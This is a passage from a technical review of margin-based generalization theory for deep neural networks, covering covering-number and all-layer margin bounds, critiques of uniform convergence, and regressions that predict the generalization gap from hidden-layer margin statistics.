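5. If training examples far outnumber the pairs of balls and classes, few test examples fall in such places.

With N balls, c classes and n training examples, this gives

test error ≤ √(2 ln 2 · c · N / n),

plus a small term for bad luck. The training error is zero because every margin is positive. Depth, width and weight norms don't appear at all, so the bound can't get worse merely because a network is large.

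The difficulty is that N, the number of balls needed to cover the data, grows exponentially with dimension. If a line takes ten balls, a square of the same width takes 100 and a cube takes 1,000. Images don't fill their whole pixel space, so N depends on their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which they vary, rather than on the number of pixels. The table applies the formula to ten classes.

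| Intrinsic dimensions | Balls needed | Bound with 50,000 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.17 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 14 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,700 | 14 trillion |

With 50,000 examples, the bound is already vacuous at four dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling every margin divides the number of balls by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the bound by 32, but this lowers the bound from 1,700 to 53, which is still vacuous. The margins also can't grow indefinitely, because two training examples of different classes at distance d can't both have input margins above d/2, whatever the network.

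The bound is loose partly because it counts all balls equally. If most images fall into a small share of the balls, a moderate training set will occupy those, and the true error can be small even when N is enormous. The bound does not take this into account because it is designed to require no knowledge of how the data are distributed. It also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, which makes it sensitive to mislabelled examples, as already described.

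Input margins are hard to compute, so Sokolić and colleagues bound them from below using the network's Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. They conclude that a bounded Jacobian norm near the training examples is "crucial" for good generalization. Their theorem shows that this condition is sufficient, given enough data, but not that it is necessary.

### Disturbing every layer at once

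Bartlett and colleagues show why the output-margin bound needs its product of spectral norms. The standard measure of complexity, applied to all ReLU networks whose product of norms is at most r, must grow in proportion to r. A bound that avoids the product needs more information than norms and output margins.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, change the margin instead. Imagine adding a disturbance to the output of every layer, each one scaled by the length of the activation vector entering that layer. The all-layer margin m(x) is the smallest total size of these disturbances, √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²), that makes the network misclassify x. For networks with zero training error, they prove that

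test error ≲ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n × √(average of 1/m(x)² over the training set),

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where C_i measures the complexity of layer i. The complexities are added. Ten layers of complexity 2 contribute 20, whereas their product would be 1,024.

A sum is enough because replacing one layer with a slightly different one changes the all-layer margin by no more than the difference between the two layers. A disturbance added right after the new layer can cancel that difference exactly, so the later layers receive the same activations as before. An output margin can change by much more, since the later layers may magnify the difference many times.

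A network that strongly amplifies small disturbances will still have small all-layer margins, but the bound now depends on how the network behaves around its training examples instead of the worst conceivable input. For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma give a computable lower bound on m(x). It depends mainly on the output margin divided, at each layer, by the length of the incoming activation vector and the sensitivity of the scores to that layer. This is close to a linearized hidden margin, measured relative to the size of the activations.

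The average of 1/m² depends on every example's margin, but small margins dominate the average. If 1% of examples have an all-layer margin of 0.01 and the rest have a margin of 1, the square root of the average is about 10, compared with 1 if all margins were 1. A bound based only on the smallest margin would use 100 instead.

Large all-layer margins also imply large input margins. Any input change that causes an error has the same effect as a disturbance after the first layer, and how much the first layer can stretch the change limits the size of that disturbance. The converse again does not hold, because a harmful disturbance in a hidden layer may not correspond to any possible image. Wei and Ma extend the theorem to adversarial robustness by taking the smallest all-layer margin over all permitted changes to an input. The extended theorem bounds the error on new examples under attack.

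### Measuring the spread of the features

Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, split the network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns inputs into activation vectors, and a classifier, which turns those vectors into scores. Their measure of spread, k-variance, compares two independent samples of k examples from the same class. It is the average distance one has to move the activation vectors of one sample to turn them into those of the other, using the best possible matching, and averaged over all such pairs of samples. Then

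test error ≤ (share of training examples with output margin ≤ γ) + average over classes of (L_c · V_c / γ) + a small term.

V_c is the k-variance of class c, with k equal to the number of training examples in that class. L_c is the largest rate at which the output margin can change as the activation vector moves. If the training set and a sample of future data lie close together and the margin changes slowly, their average margins must be similar.

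This bound is smaller when classes form tight clusters, as well as when margins are large. In d dimensions, k-variance can shrink as slowly as k^(−1/d), but for tightly clustered vectors it shrinks like k^(−1/2). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so up to constants these rates give 0.43 in ten dimensions and 0.014 for tight clusters. The covering argument's problem with dimension remains, but training can reduce it by clustering each class in a hidden layer. Training can't do this in pixel space because the images there are fixed.

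The theorem's normalized margins also reflect whether labels are corrupted. Chuang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with random labels. Both fitted their training sets perfectly, but their generalization gaps were 12.9% and 89.7%, respectively. Raw output margins and linearized margins at a hidden layer hardly separated the two networks, but the same margins did once they were divided by k-variance and L_c.

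The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the values computed in practice. The proof assumes that the encoder is fixed before the training examples are drawn, but in practice the network learns its encoder from those same examples. Computing L_c exactly is NP-hard, so Chuang and colleagues use the steepest gradient found on the training set, which may be too small. They also prove a version for linearized margins, where they set the constant to 1. In a ReLU network, however, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the linearized margin jumps with it, so in general no finite constant satisfies the theorem. The measure may still predict well, which the next sections examine.

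### Why an upper bound doesn't rank networks

All these theorems give only an upper limit on test error, so they do not show that the network with larger margins will have the lower error, though people often read them that way. Suppose network A has a bound of 0.3 and network B a bound of 0.5. A's true error could still be 0.25 and B's 0.05. To rank the two correctly, the bound would have to be about equally loose for both, which none of the theorems guarantees. The theorems also do not imply that small margins cause errors, since a network can generalize well for reasons the bound does not account for.

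*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports results showing that the bounds are loose and can rank networks poorly. Li and Xu trained seven fully connected networks, from 64 to 4,096 units wide, on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The generalization gaps were all between 1.6% and 2.2%, while the spectrally normalized measure of Bartlett and colleagues ranged from 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶. Dividing these values by the number of examples and taking the square root still gives results in the hundreds of thousands. The network with the smallest gap had the second-largest value, and Kendall's rank correlation between measure and gap works out to about 0.24. Because the gaps are so similar, their differences are partly noise. This makes the correlation weak evidence of poor ranking, but it doesn't affect the evidence that the bounds are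 loose.

The usual reply, which Schapire and colleagues gave for boosting, is that a bound can be too large and still show how test error varies. The comparison of true and random labels supports this for large differences between networks. However, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, and in some cases impossible to compute. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead describes one family of norm-based bounds as giving non-vacuous estimates for practical networks. Much of the disagreement probably arises because PAC-Bayesian bounds typically apply to the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one, and a small bound on that average doesn't automatically hold for the trained network itself.

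### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) make a more basic criticism in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They first found that some bounds also change in the wrong direction as training data is added. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. With n training examples, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Four times as much data thus cut test error by almost half but made the bounds at least about 2.6 times as large. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

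Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind most such bounds. The method shows that, for nearly every possible training set, training error is close to true error for all classifiers in some collection at once, including the trained one. Discarding classifiers that training would never produce can tighten this guarantee, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which even the smallest usable collection gives a vacuous guarantee.

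Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal the class and a very large number D that contain only noise. After one training step, the informative coordinates add 4 to the score of the correct class. On a new example, the noise adds almost nothing if D is much larger than the number of training examples, so nearly all test predictions are correct. On a training example, however, the noise adds about 32, because the classifier has partly memorized it.

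If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score falls to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of them wrong even though it has almost no test error. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound therefore has to cover the reversed dataset too, so it can't guarantee that training and test error differ by less than almost 100%.

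A ReLU network trained normally showed the same effect. The two classes lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, a distance of 0.1, and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all the moved points. Around each training point, the region the network assigned to its class extended to the other sphere. The boundary should have been closer in that direction, but random test points almost never fell where this caused an error.

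The proof behind this objection covers two-sided guarantees, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. A one-sided method could escape it, though Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayesian bounds don't. They also allow that uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the objection doesn't conflict with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. That theorem concerns learning under every possible data distribution, while the objection concerns one algorithm on one distribution. The objection doesn't directly apply to the covering argument for input margins, which doesn't compare errors across a collection of classifiers, but that argument has a separate problem in the number of balls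 it needs.

### Theory since 2025

Recent work mostly treats margin bounds as valid but too loose to explain modern networks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this point about uniform convergence bounds for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Researchers still derive margin bounds for other kinds of models, as Hur (2026) does in *When Quantum Meets AI* for neural networks that run on quantum computers. For ordinary deep networks, some theorists have moved from margins to the geometry of hidden layers.

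Li and Xu assign each trained network its own complexity d, which depends mainly on how many directions its activation vectors occupy at each layer. The generalization gap is then at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. On the seven MNIST networks, d was around 5 × 10⁷, many orders of magnitude below the spectral measure, but the bound was still about 30 with 60,000 examples. d had mixed success in ranking networks by their gap. Kendall's rank correlation between d and the gap comes to about 0.05 for the MNIST networks and 0.73 for six residual networks of different depths on CIFAR-10.

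Their main theorem also involves properties of the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. A version that uses only the training set needs an extra condition, and Li and Xu leave open how to verify that condition from the regularity of the features. Giving each network its own complexity doesn't by itself answer Nagarajan and Kolter, who state that their result also covers bounds with a different value for each classifier.

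Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, derive a bound from the intrinsic dimension d of a layer's activation vectors and the sensitivity of the later layers, without using margins. Its main term shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples. As with k-variance, the bound is smaller for networks that compress their data into few dimensions. The theorem treats the network as fixed, so it applies to examples not used in training. If those examples are labelled, one could measure the error directly.

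## Predicting the generalization gap from hidden-layer margins

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues studied generalization statistically, without the guarantee that a generalization bound provides. They trained hundreds of networks, measured margins at several layers of each, and fitted a formula that predicts the generalization gap from those margins. Much of the later work on margins as predictors builds on this study.

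### From a network to twenty numbers

The method turns each trained network into a list of 20 numbers:

1. Choose four evenly spaced places in the network, namely the input and three hidden layers.
2. Compute the linearized margin of every training example at each of these layers, under the Euclidean norm.
3. Discard the examples that the network misclassifies.
4. Divide the margins at each layer by the spread of that layer's activations.
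5. Describe the distribution of margins at each layer by five statistics.
6. Take the logarithm of each statistic.

Jiang and colleagues measure margins at four layers regardless of a network's depth, so every network has the same number of margin statistics. For each example, they measure the distance only to the boundary with the highest-scoring wrong class. This saves computation, but that boundary isn't always the nearest.

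Three of the five statistics are the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ (the median) and Q₃. The other two, called fences, mark how far the distribution extends beyond the quartiles, up to 1.5 times the distance between Q₁ and Q₃. If the quartiles are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the upper fence can't exceed 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so one example with a margin of 5 doesn't affect it. The lower fence can't fall below zero, because all the remaining margins are positive.

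A linear regression then predicts the gap from the 20 statistics θ₁, …, θ₂₀:

predicted gap = b + a₁ log θ₁ + a₂ log θ₂ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀.

The regression fits the coefficients a₁, …, a₂₀ and the constant b by minimizing the squared error on networks whose gaps are known. Logarithms let the formula use ratios, since log Q₃ − log Q₁ is the logarithm of Q₃/Q₁. They are also defined only for positive numbers, which is one reason for discarding misclassified examples. Jiang and colleagues chose this form because it is simple, and they don't claim that the true relation has it.

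### Removing the scale of a layer

The fourth step deals with the scaling problem of hidden margins mentioned earlier. Suppose an example lies 0.6 from the decision boundary at a hidden layer whose activations have a spread of 3. If we double that layer's weights and biases and halve the next layer's weights, the network computes the same scores for every image, because a ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output and the next layer undoes the doubling. But the hidden layer's activation vectors are now twice as long and the boundary has moved outwards by the same factor, so the hidden margin has grown to 1.2.

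The spread has also doubled, from 3 to 6, so the ratio is 0.2 in both cases. Jiang and colleagues define the spread as the square root of the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of each unit's activation in the layer over the training set. If three units have variances of 4, 4 and 1, the spread is √9 = 3.

At the input layer, the activations are the images themselves, so all networks trained on the same images have the same input spread. Dividing by it doesn't affect how their input margins compare.

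The normalization corrects for rescaling a whole layer, but not for other changes that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose we give the layer in the example extra units whose activations vary from image to image but have zero weight in the next layer. If these units have a spread of 4, the total spread rises from 3 to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance is still 0.6, so the normalized margin falls from 0.2 to 0.12, even though the scores are unchanged.

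Normalizing hidden margins makes layers of different widths hard to compare. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, trained fully connected networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. Wider networks should generalize better in this setting, and their input margins grew, but their normalized hidden margins shrank. Without the normalization, the hidden margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width, so Mouton attributes the decrease to the normalization.

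### Three pools of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three pools of networks. One contains nine-layer convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other two contain 32-layer residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcut connections carry activations past some of the layers.

| Pool | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
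| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 60 to 90.5 | 1 to 35 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 83 to 93.5 | 6 to 13.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 12 to 73 | 1 to 75 |

To get such different gaps, they varied the width of the networks, the penalty on large weights, the normalization of activations during training, and whether training used shifted and flipped copies of the images. In the convolutional pool they also varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, and gave some networks wrong labels for 20% of the training images. In the ResNet pools they varied the learning rate.

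They released all 756 networks in 2019 as DEMOGEN (Deep Model Generalization), along with each network's training and test performance. Jiang (2019) explains in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* that the collection lets other researchers study generalization without training hundreds of networks themselves.

The measure of success is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average gap).

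An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average gap for every network. Jiang and colleagues report two versions. Adjusted R² measures the fit on the networks used to fit the coefficients, with a deduction for the number of statistics. With 20 statistics and 216 networks, this deduction increases the unexplained share by about 10%. Held-out R² comes from fitting the formula to 90% of the networks and testing it on the other 10%, averaged over ten such splits. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

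The full method reached an adjusted R² of 0.94 for the convolutional networks, 0.87 for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the ResNets on CIFAR-100. The held-out values were 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96.

R² depends on how much the gaps vary within a pool, so the pool with the highest R² may not have the smallest prediction errors. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.96 means a typical error of 4 points. If their standard deviation is 2 points, an R² of 0.81 means a typical error of about 0.9 points.

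### Which parts of the method matter

Jiang and colleagues repeated the regression with parts of the method removed or replaced, and with three older measures as baselines. Each cell shows adjusted R², then held-out R².

| Numbers used for prediction | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Without normalization | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
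| Without logarithms | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Moments instead of quartiles | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Best four statistics | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Input layer only | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Baseline: output margin, spectrally normalized | 0.73 / 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
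| Baseline: input margin from the Jacobian | 0.42 / negative | 0.20 / negative | 0.47 / negative |
| Baseline: margin penalty of Elsayed and colleagues | 0.35 / negative | 0.68 / negative | 0.74 / negative |

The moments are the average margin, the square root of the average squared margin, and so on up to the fifth power. They work almost as well as quartiles, so the choice of summary matters little. Using several layers matters more, at least for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where no single layer exceeds 0.44 but all four together reach 0.87.

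The spectrally normalized output margins come from the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. They predict the generalization gap fairly well for a measure that wasn't designed for numerical prediction, but four well-chosen statistics from two hidden layers predict it better. Jiang and colleagues left this baseline out for the ResNets because it isn't clear how to apply the bound to networks with shortcut connections.

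Jiang and colleagues argue that margins can't capture the generalization gap without normalization, yet leaving it out lowers adjusted R² by only 0.02 to 0.05. This is probably because the regression can remove the scale by itself. Multiplying every margin at a layer by the same constant adds the same amount to the logarithms of all five statistics, so the prediction doesn't change if the layer's five coefficients sum to zero.

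The published coefficients come close to this. For the second hidden layer of the convolutional networks, they are about −0.01 for the lower fence, 0.08 for the first quartile, 1.40 for the median, −3.79 for the third quartile and 2.25 for the upper fence, which add up to only −0.07. Doubling every margin at that layer would therefore lower the predicted gap by about 5 percentage points. Raising the third quartile alone by 2% would lower it by 7 or 8 points. At the first hidden layer the coefficients add up to 0.05, so doubling every margin there would slightly raise the predicted gap.

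Individual coefficients are unreliable when the statistics are correlated, as quartiles are, but the formula is still clearly far more sensitive to the shape of a margin distribution than to its overall size. A high R² shows that margin distributions contain information about the generalization gap, but it doesn't confirm margin theory's prediction that networks with larger margins have smaller gaps.

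### Input margins in the same experiment

People sometimes cite this study as evidence that input margins don't predict generalization. The Jacobian-based baseline, which follows Sokolić and colleagues, supports that reading. Its adjusted R² was only 0.42, 0.20 and 0.47 in the three pools, and its held-out R² was negative in all of them. However, a few very inaccurate predictions in one of the ten splits can make the average negative, so the negative values may exaggerate how bad its typical predictions were.

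The linearized input margin did much better. A predictor using only five statistics from the input layer reached a held-out R² of 0.73 for the convolutional networks and 0.81 for the ResNets on CIFAR-100. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, R² was 0.02, about as good as always guessing the average gap. How well input margins predict the gap therefore depends on the method used to estimate them and on the networks being compared.

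Of the 20 statistics, the lower fence of the input margins was the best single predictor of the gap in the convolutional pool. Its F-score, a measure of the strength of a linear relation, implies that it alone explains about 59% of the variation in the gap, while the upper fence of the input margins explains about 2%. But an F-score doesn't give the direction of the relation. Networks that fit their training data poorly tend to have many examples close to the boundary, and some of these networks have small gaps because their training accuracy is low. In this pool, having many examples close to the boundary could therefore go with a small gap rather than a large one.

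One of the paper's figures compares three convolutional networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. As test accuracy rises, the hidden-layer margins grow but the input margins shrink slightly, the opposite of what we would expect if larger input margins went with better generalization. The figure covers only three networks, and the least accurate one was trained on partly wrong labels. In Mouton's more controlled experiments, wrong labels made input margins smaller, so other differences in training probably affected the comparison.

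Another figure in the same paper shows the opposite. It compares two ResNets with the same architecture and training settings, one with 61% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other with 44% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network has larger normalized margins at every layer, including the input. But the datasets differ, and a network that separates 100 classes needs more boundaries than one that separates ten.

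### How far the predictions carry

Fitting the formula requires networks with known generalization gaps, and measuring those gaps requires a test set. Anyone with a test set for the same task can use it to measure a new network's gap directly. The method would be more useful if a formula fitted on one task worked on another where test data are scarce.

The main results don't test this, because the fitted and held-out networks always came from the same pool. For the ResNet pools, Jiang and colleagues trained three networks with each combination of settings, so in a random split almost every held-out network would have the same settings as at least one network used for fitting.

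They also fitted a single formula to several pools at once. Held-out R² was 0.88 for both CIFAR-10 pools together, 0.95 for both ResNet pools and 0.93 for all three, so one set of coefficients can describe quite different networks. But these tests used networks from every pool to fit the formula, so they don't show how well it would predict the gap for a new dataset or architecture.

Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019), in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, tested transfer directly on a much simpler problem, telling apart the points of two interlocking spirals in the plane. They created 27 versions, varying the number of loops, the amount of noise and the number of training examples, and trained up to 13,500 small networks. The table gives the held-out R² of a linear formula and of a recurrent neural network, which processes the margin statistics one layer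 at a time.

| How the predictor was fitted and tested | Linear formula | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor per version, familiar training settings | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| One predictor per version, new training settings | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| One predictor for all versions | 0.390 | 0.584 |
| One predictor for all, tested on new versions | 0.338 | 0.555 |

The second row suggests that near-twins don't explain the high R² within a pool, because the held-out networks had settings that were absent from the data used to fit the predictor. The drop in the third row shows how much the relation between margins and the gap depends on the data. Yak and colleagues point out that tightly coiled spirals bring the two classes closer together, which makes the input margins small in any network. Their linear formula also added up the statistics of all layers, which made it simpler than the original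 and may account for part of the drop. The recurrent network kept the layers separate and did better, but still far worse than a predictor fitted to one version of the task.

A network can also have a small gap because it fits its training data poorly. Jiang and colleagues produced some of their small gaps by penalizing large weights so strongly that training accuracy fell. A network with 61% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has a gap of 1 point, while a much better one with 100% and 90% has a gap of 10 points. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that 162 of the 216 ResNets on CIFAR-10 had at least 97% training accuracy, so a quarter fell below that level. The formula might therefore partly be detecting which networks fit their training data poorly. Jiang and colleagues didn't include training accuracy alone as a baseline, which would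 have been useful.

Mouton's results suggest that poor fit is not the whole explanation. Mouton repeated the regression on eight other pools, in which every network had a training accuracy of about 99% or more. Hidden margins alone gave a held-out R² of 0.93 to 0.96 in three of these pools and 0.69 in a fourth. Input margins gave 0.60 to 0.86 in the first three and roughly zero in the fourth.

The method failed in some of the other pools, partly because 20 statistics are too many for a small pool. The smallest pool had only 21 networks for fitting, and the average held-out R² was about −2,200. Using two statistics per layer instead of five raised that R² to 0.80. Two pools were still hard to predict, which Mouton attributes to the small differences in test accuracy within them.

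The formula also has a strong competitor as a practical tool. Zhang and colleagues measured a classifier's accuracy on labelled images generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on the classifier's own training set. A GAN learns to produce new images resembling its training data. A straight line fitted to this one accuracy number reached a held-out R² of 0.995, 0.92 and 0.99 on the three DEMOGEN pools, compared with 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 for the margin statistics. Although accuracy on generated images predicts real accuracy well, it doesn't explain what makes one network generalize better than another.

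### Choosing a network by its margins

One can also use the margin statistics without fitting a regression, by choosing the network with the largest margins. Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing*, for networks that detect whether someone has pasted part of one photograph into another. Such detectors often fail when the forger sharpens, denoises or compresses the result. Three copies of one detector, trained from different random starting points, all reached 84% accuracy on unprocessed images but averaged 72%, 74% and 66% on processed ones.

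Simon de Kergunic and colleagues trained 200 variants of this detector and tested them on 20 kinds of processing. They excluded 62 variants with less than 75% accuracy on unprocessed images, because a detector that starts out inaccurate has little accuracy to lose. For each remaining variant, they summed the normalized hidden-margin statistics, or their squares, into a single score. Variants with higher scores generally lost less accuracy on processed images, though with the unsquared sum this trend reversed slightly among the highest scores.

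This is more direct evidence for large margins than a fitted formula, because nobody adjusted the sign or size of any coefficient. However, it comes from a single architecture and concerns images altered after training rather than fresh examples from the same source. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues found that measures that predict performance on ordinary test images may not predict it on corrupted ones (*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, 2026).

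### What hidden layers might add

Jiang and colleagues motivate hidden margins by comparing a deep network to a support vector machine with a nonlinear map. The layers before a hidden layer act as the map, and the layers after it classify the resulting features. If margins matter for a classifier that works on raw inputs, they should also matter for one that works on features. Jiang and colleagues call this a conjecture and leave open which properties of hidden layers contain the additional information. The comparison is imperfect because a network, unlike a support vector machine, learns its map during training.

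Mouton suggests that hidden layers act as a "feature selector". Euclidean distance in pixel space treats two changes of the same size equally, even if one alters the object in the photograph and the other only adds faint noise. If the hidden layers suppress changes that don't occur in real images, distances between activation vectors would correspond better to meaningful differences, and margins measured in those layers would be more relevant to new photographs.

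Margins become more informative from layer to layer in two of the DEMOGEN pools, as would be expected if each layer only removed more of the irrelevant variation. The table gives the adjusted R² for each layer used alone.

| Layer | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| First hidden layer measured | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
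| Second | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

For the ResNets on CIFAR-100, however, margins at the first of the three hidden layers predict the gap best by far, and those at the last predict it worse than margins at the input. For the forgery detectors, a follow-up paper by Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2025), *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages*, reports that margins at the first and last layers were related to the loss of accuracy, but found no such relation in between. They suggest that the first layer captures general features and the last separates the classes, while the middle layers only prepare for that separation. This explanation fits their detectors but not the ResNets on CIFAR-100.

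One way to test the feature-selector idea is to find boundary points in a hidden layer, identify the images that produce them, and check whether those images differ meaningfully from the originals. Mouton tried this for convolutional networks, using a method that another researcher had reported to work for fully connected ones, but could not get it to work.

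## Whether margin-based predictions survive stricter tests

The regressions of Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues show that hidden margins can predict the generalization gap within a pool of networks. Successful prediction doesn't establish either of two stronger conclusions that people often draw: that large margins explain good generalization, and that training a network to have larger margins will improve it.

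### One setting that moves both

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as network depth or learning rate. Suppose greater depth enlarges margins and also reduces the generalization gap for reasons unrelated to margins. Margins will then predict the gap across networks of different depths, even if they don't predict it among networks of equal depth.

Suppose four shallow networks have generalization gaps near 20 points and four deep ones have gaps near 10. If a measure correctly orders all 16 pairs of unequal depth but only half of the 12 pairs of equal depth, it is right on 22 pairs and wrong on 6. Kendall's rank correlation is then (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, over all pairs, but zero over the pairs of equal depth.

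In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) designed a test to expose measures that correlate with generalization mainly because they track a single hyperparameter. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay (the penalty on large weights) and width. They then computed rank correlations only among networks that differed in one hyperparameter, and averaged them. In their pool, a measure that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have an overall rank correlation of 0.362, but a controlled average of only 0.11.

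They tested only output margins. Their measure was the inverse of the 10th percentile of the training set's output margins, so a positive correlation means larger margins go with smaller generalization gaps. The correlation was weak, at 0.124 overall and 0.121 in the controlled average. (An appendix prints the same figures with the opposite sign, probably because it uses the margin instead of its inverse.) The controlled average includes correlations of 0.758 when only depth varied and −0.593 when only dropout varied. More dropout made both the output margins and the gap smaller.

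Part of this weakness comes from the study's design. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, to keep poorly fitted networks out of the comparison. With two classes, the loss on an example with output margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6. Networks with the same loss therefore can't differ much in their typical output margin, but their hidden and input margins can vary more.

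Normalizing the output margin by the product of the layers' spectral norms, as in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, made its predictions worse. The resulting complexity measure had a correlation of −0.570 overall and −0.456 in the controlled average, so networks with higher measured complexity usually had smaller generalization gaps. The product of norms alone gave −0.559 and −0.482, which suggests that the norms caused the negative correlation and the margin made little difference. The best measure in the study, with correlations of 0.484 and 0.516, was a form of sharpness based on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%.

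Averaging results across experiments can hide failures, even when the experiments are controlled. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures derived from the 2019 study and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental environment. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the environments that used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but none was reliable on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

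### A competition with a stricter score

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, ran a public contest, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, with eight tasks. Each task had dozens of networks that shared a training dataset and a type of architecture. Contestants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps.

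The contest's design addressed doubts about the earlier regressions in two ways. The organizers trained every network to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed loss, so a measure couldn't succeed by detecting which networks fitted their data poorly. They also let contestants download the networks of only two tasks and chose the winner using four hidden tasks, so a formula with 20 coefficients tuned to one pool of networks would have been of little use.

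The score is a conditional mutual information. For each task, the organizers compute it as follows:

1. For every pair of networks, record which one has the larger gap and which one the measure rates higher.
2. Calculate how much the measure's answer reduces the uncertainty about the true answer, as a share of that uncertainty. The result is 0 if the measure is uninformative and 1 if it settles the matter.
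3. Repeat the calculation within groups of networks that share the same value of one or more hyperparameters, and average over the groups.
4. Keep the lowest result over all choices of hyperparameters to hold fixed.

In the example with eight networks, the measure is right on 79% of all pairs, which gives a mutual information of 0.25 if each pair counts in both orders. Within each depth it is right on half the pairs, so the mutual information and the final score are both 0. A measure that was right on 75% of pairs in every group would score 0.19, and one that was right on 90% would score 0.53, so a score that looks low can still come from a measure that predicts usefully.

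The contestant gjin (2020) pointed out in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning Forum* that the scoring program counted each pair of networks in only one order, which makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose the first network has the larger gap in 90 of 100 pairs. A measure that always rates the first network higher is right 90 times, but its mutual information is 0 because its answer never varies. Another measure that is also right 90 times, but makes five errors in each direction, has a mutual information of 0.09 before normalization.

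The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship. A measure that is wrong on 90% of pairs is as informative as one that is right on 90%, because its predictions could be reversed. Under the organizers' definition, the direction could even differ between groups of networks. A high score for margins therefore shows that they contain information about the gap, but not that larger margins go with smaller gaps.

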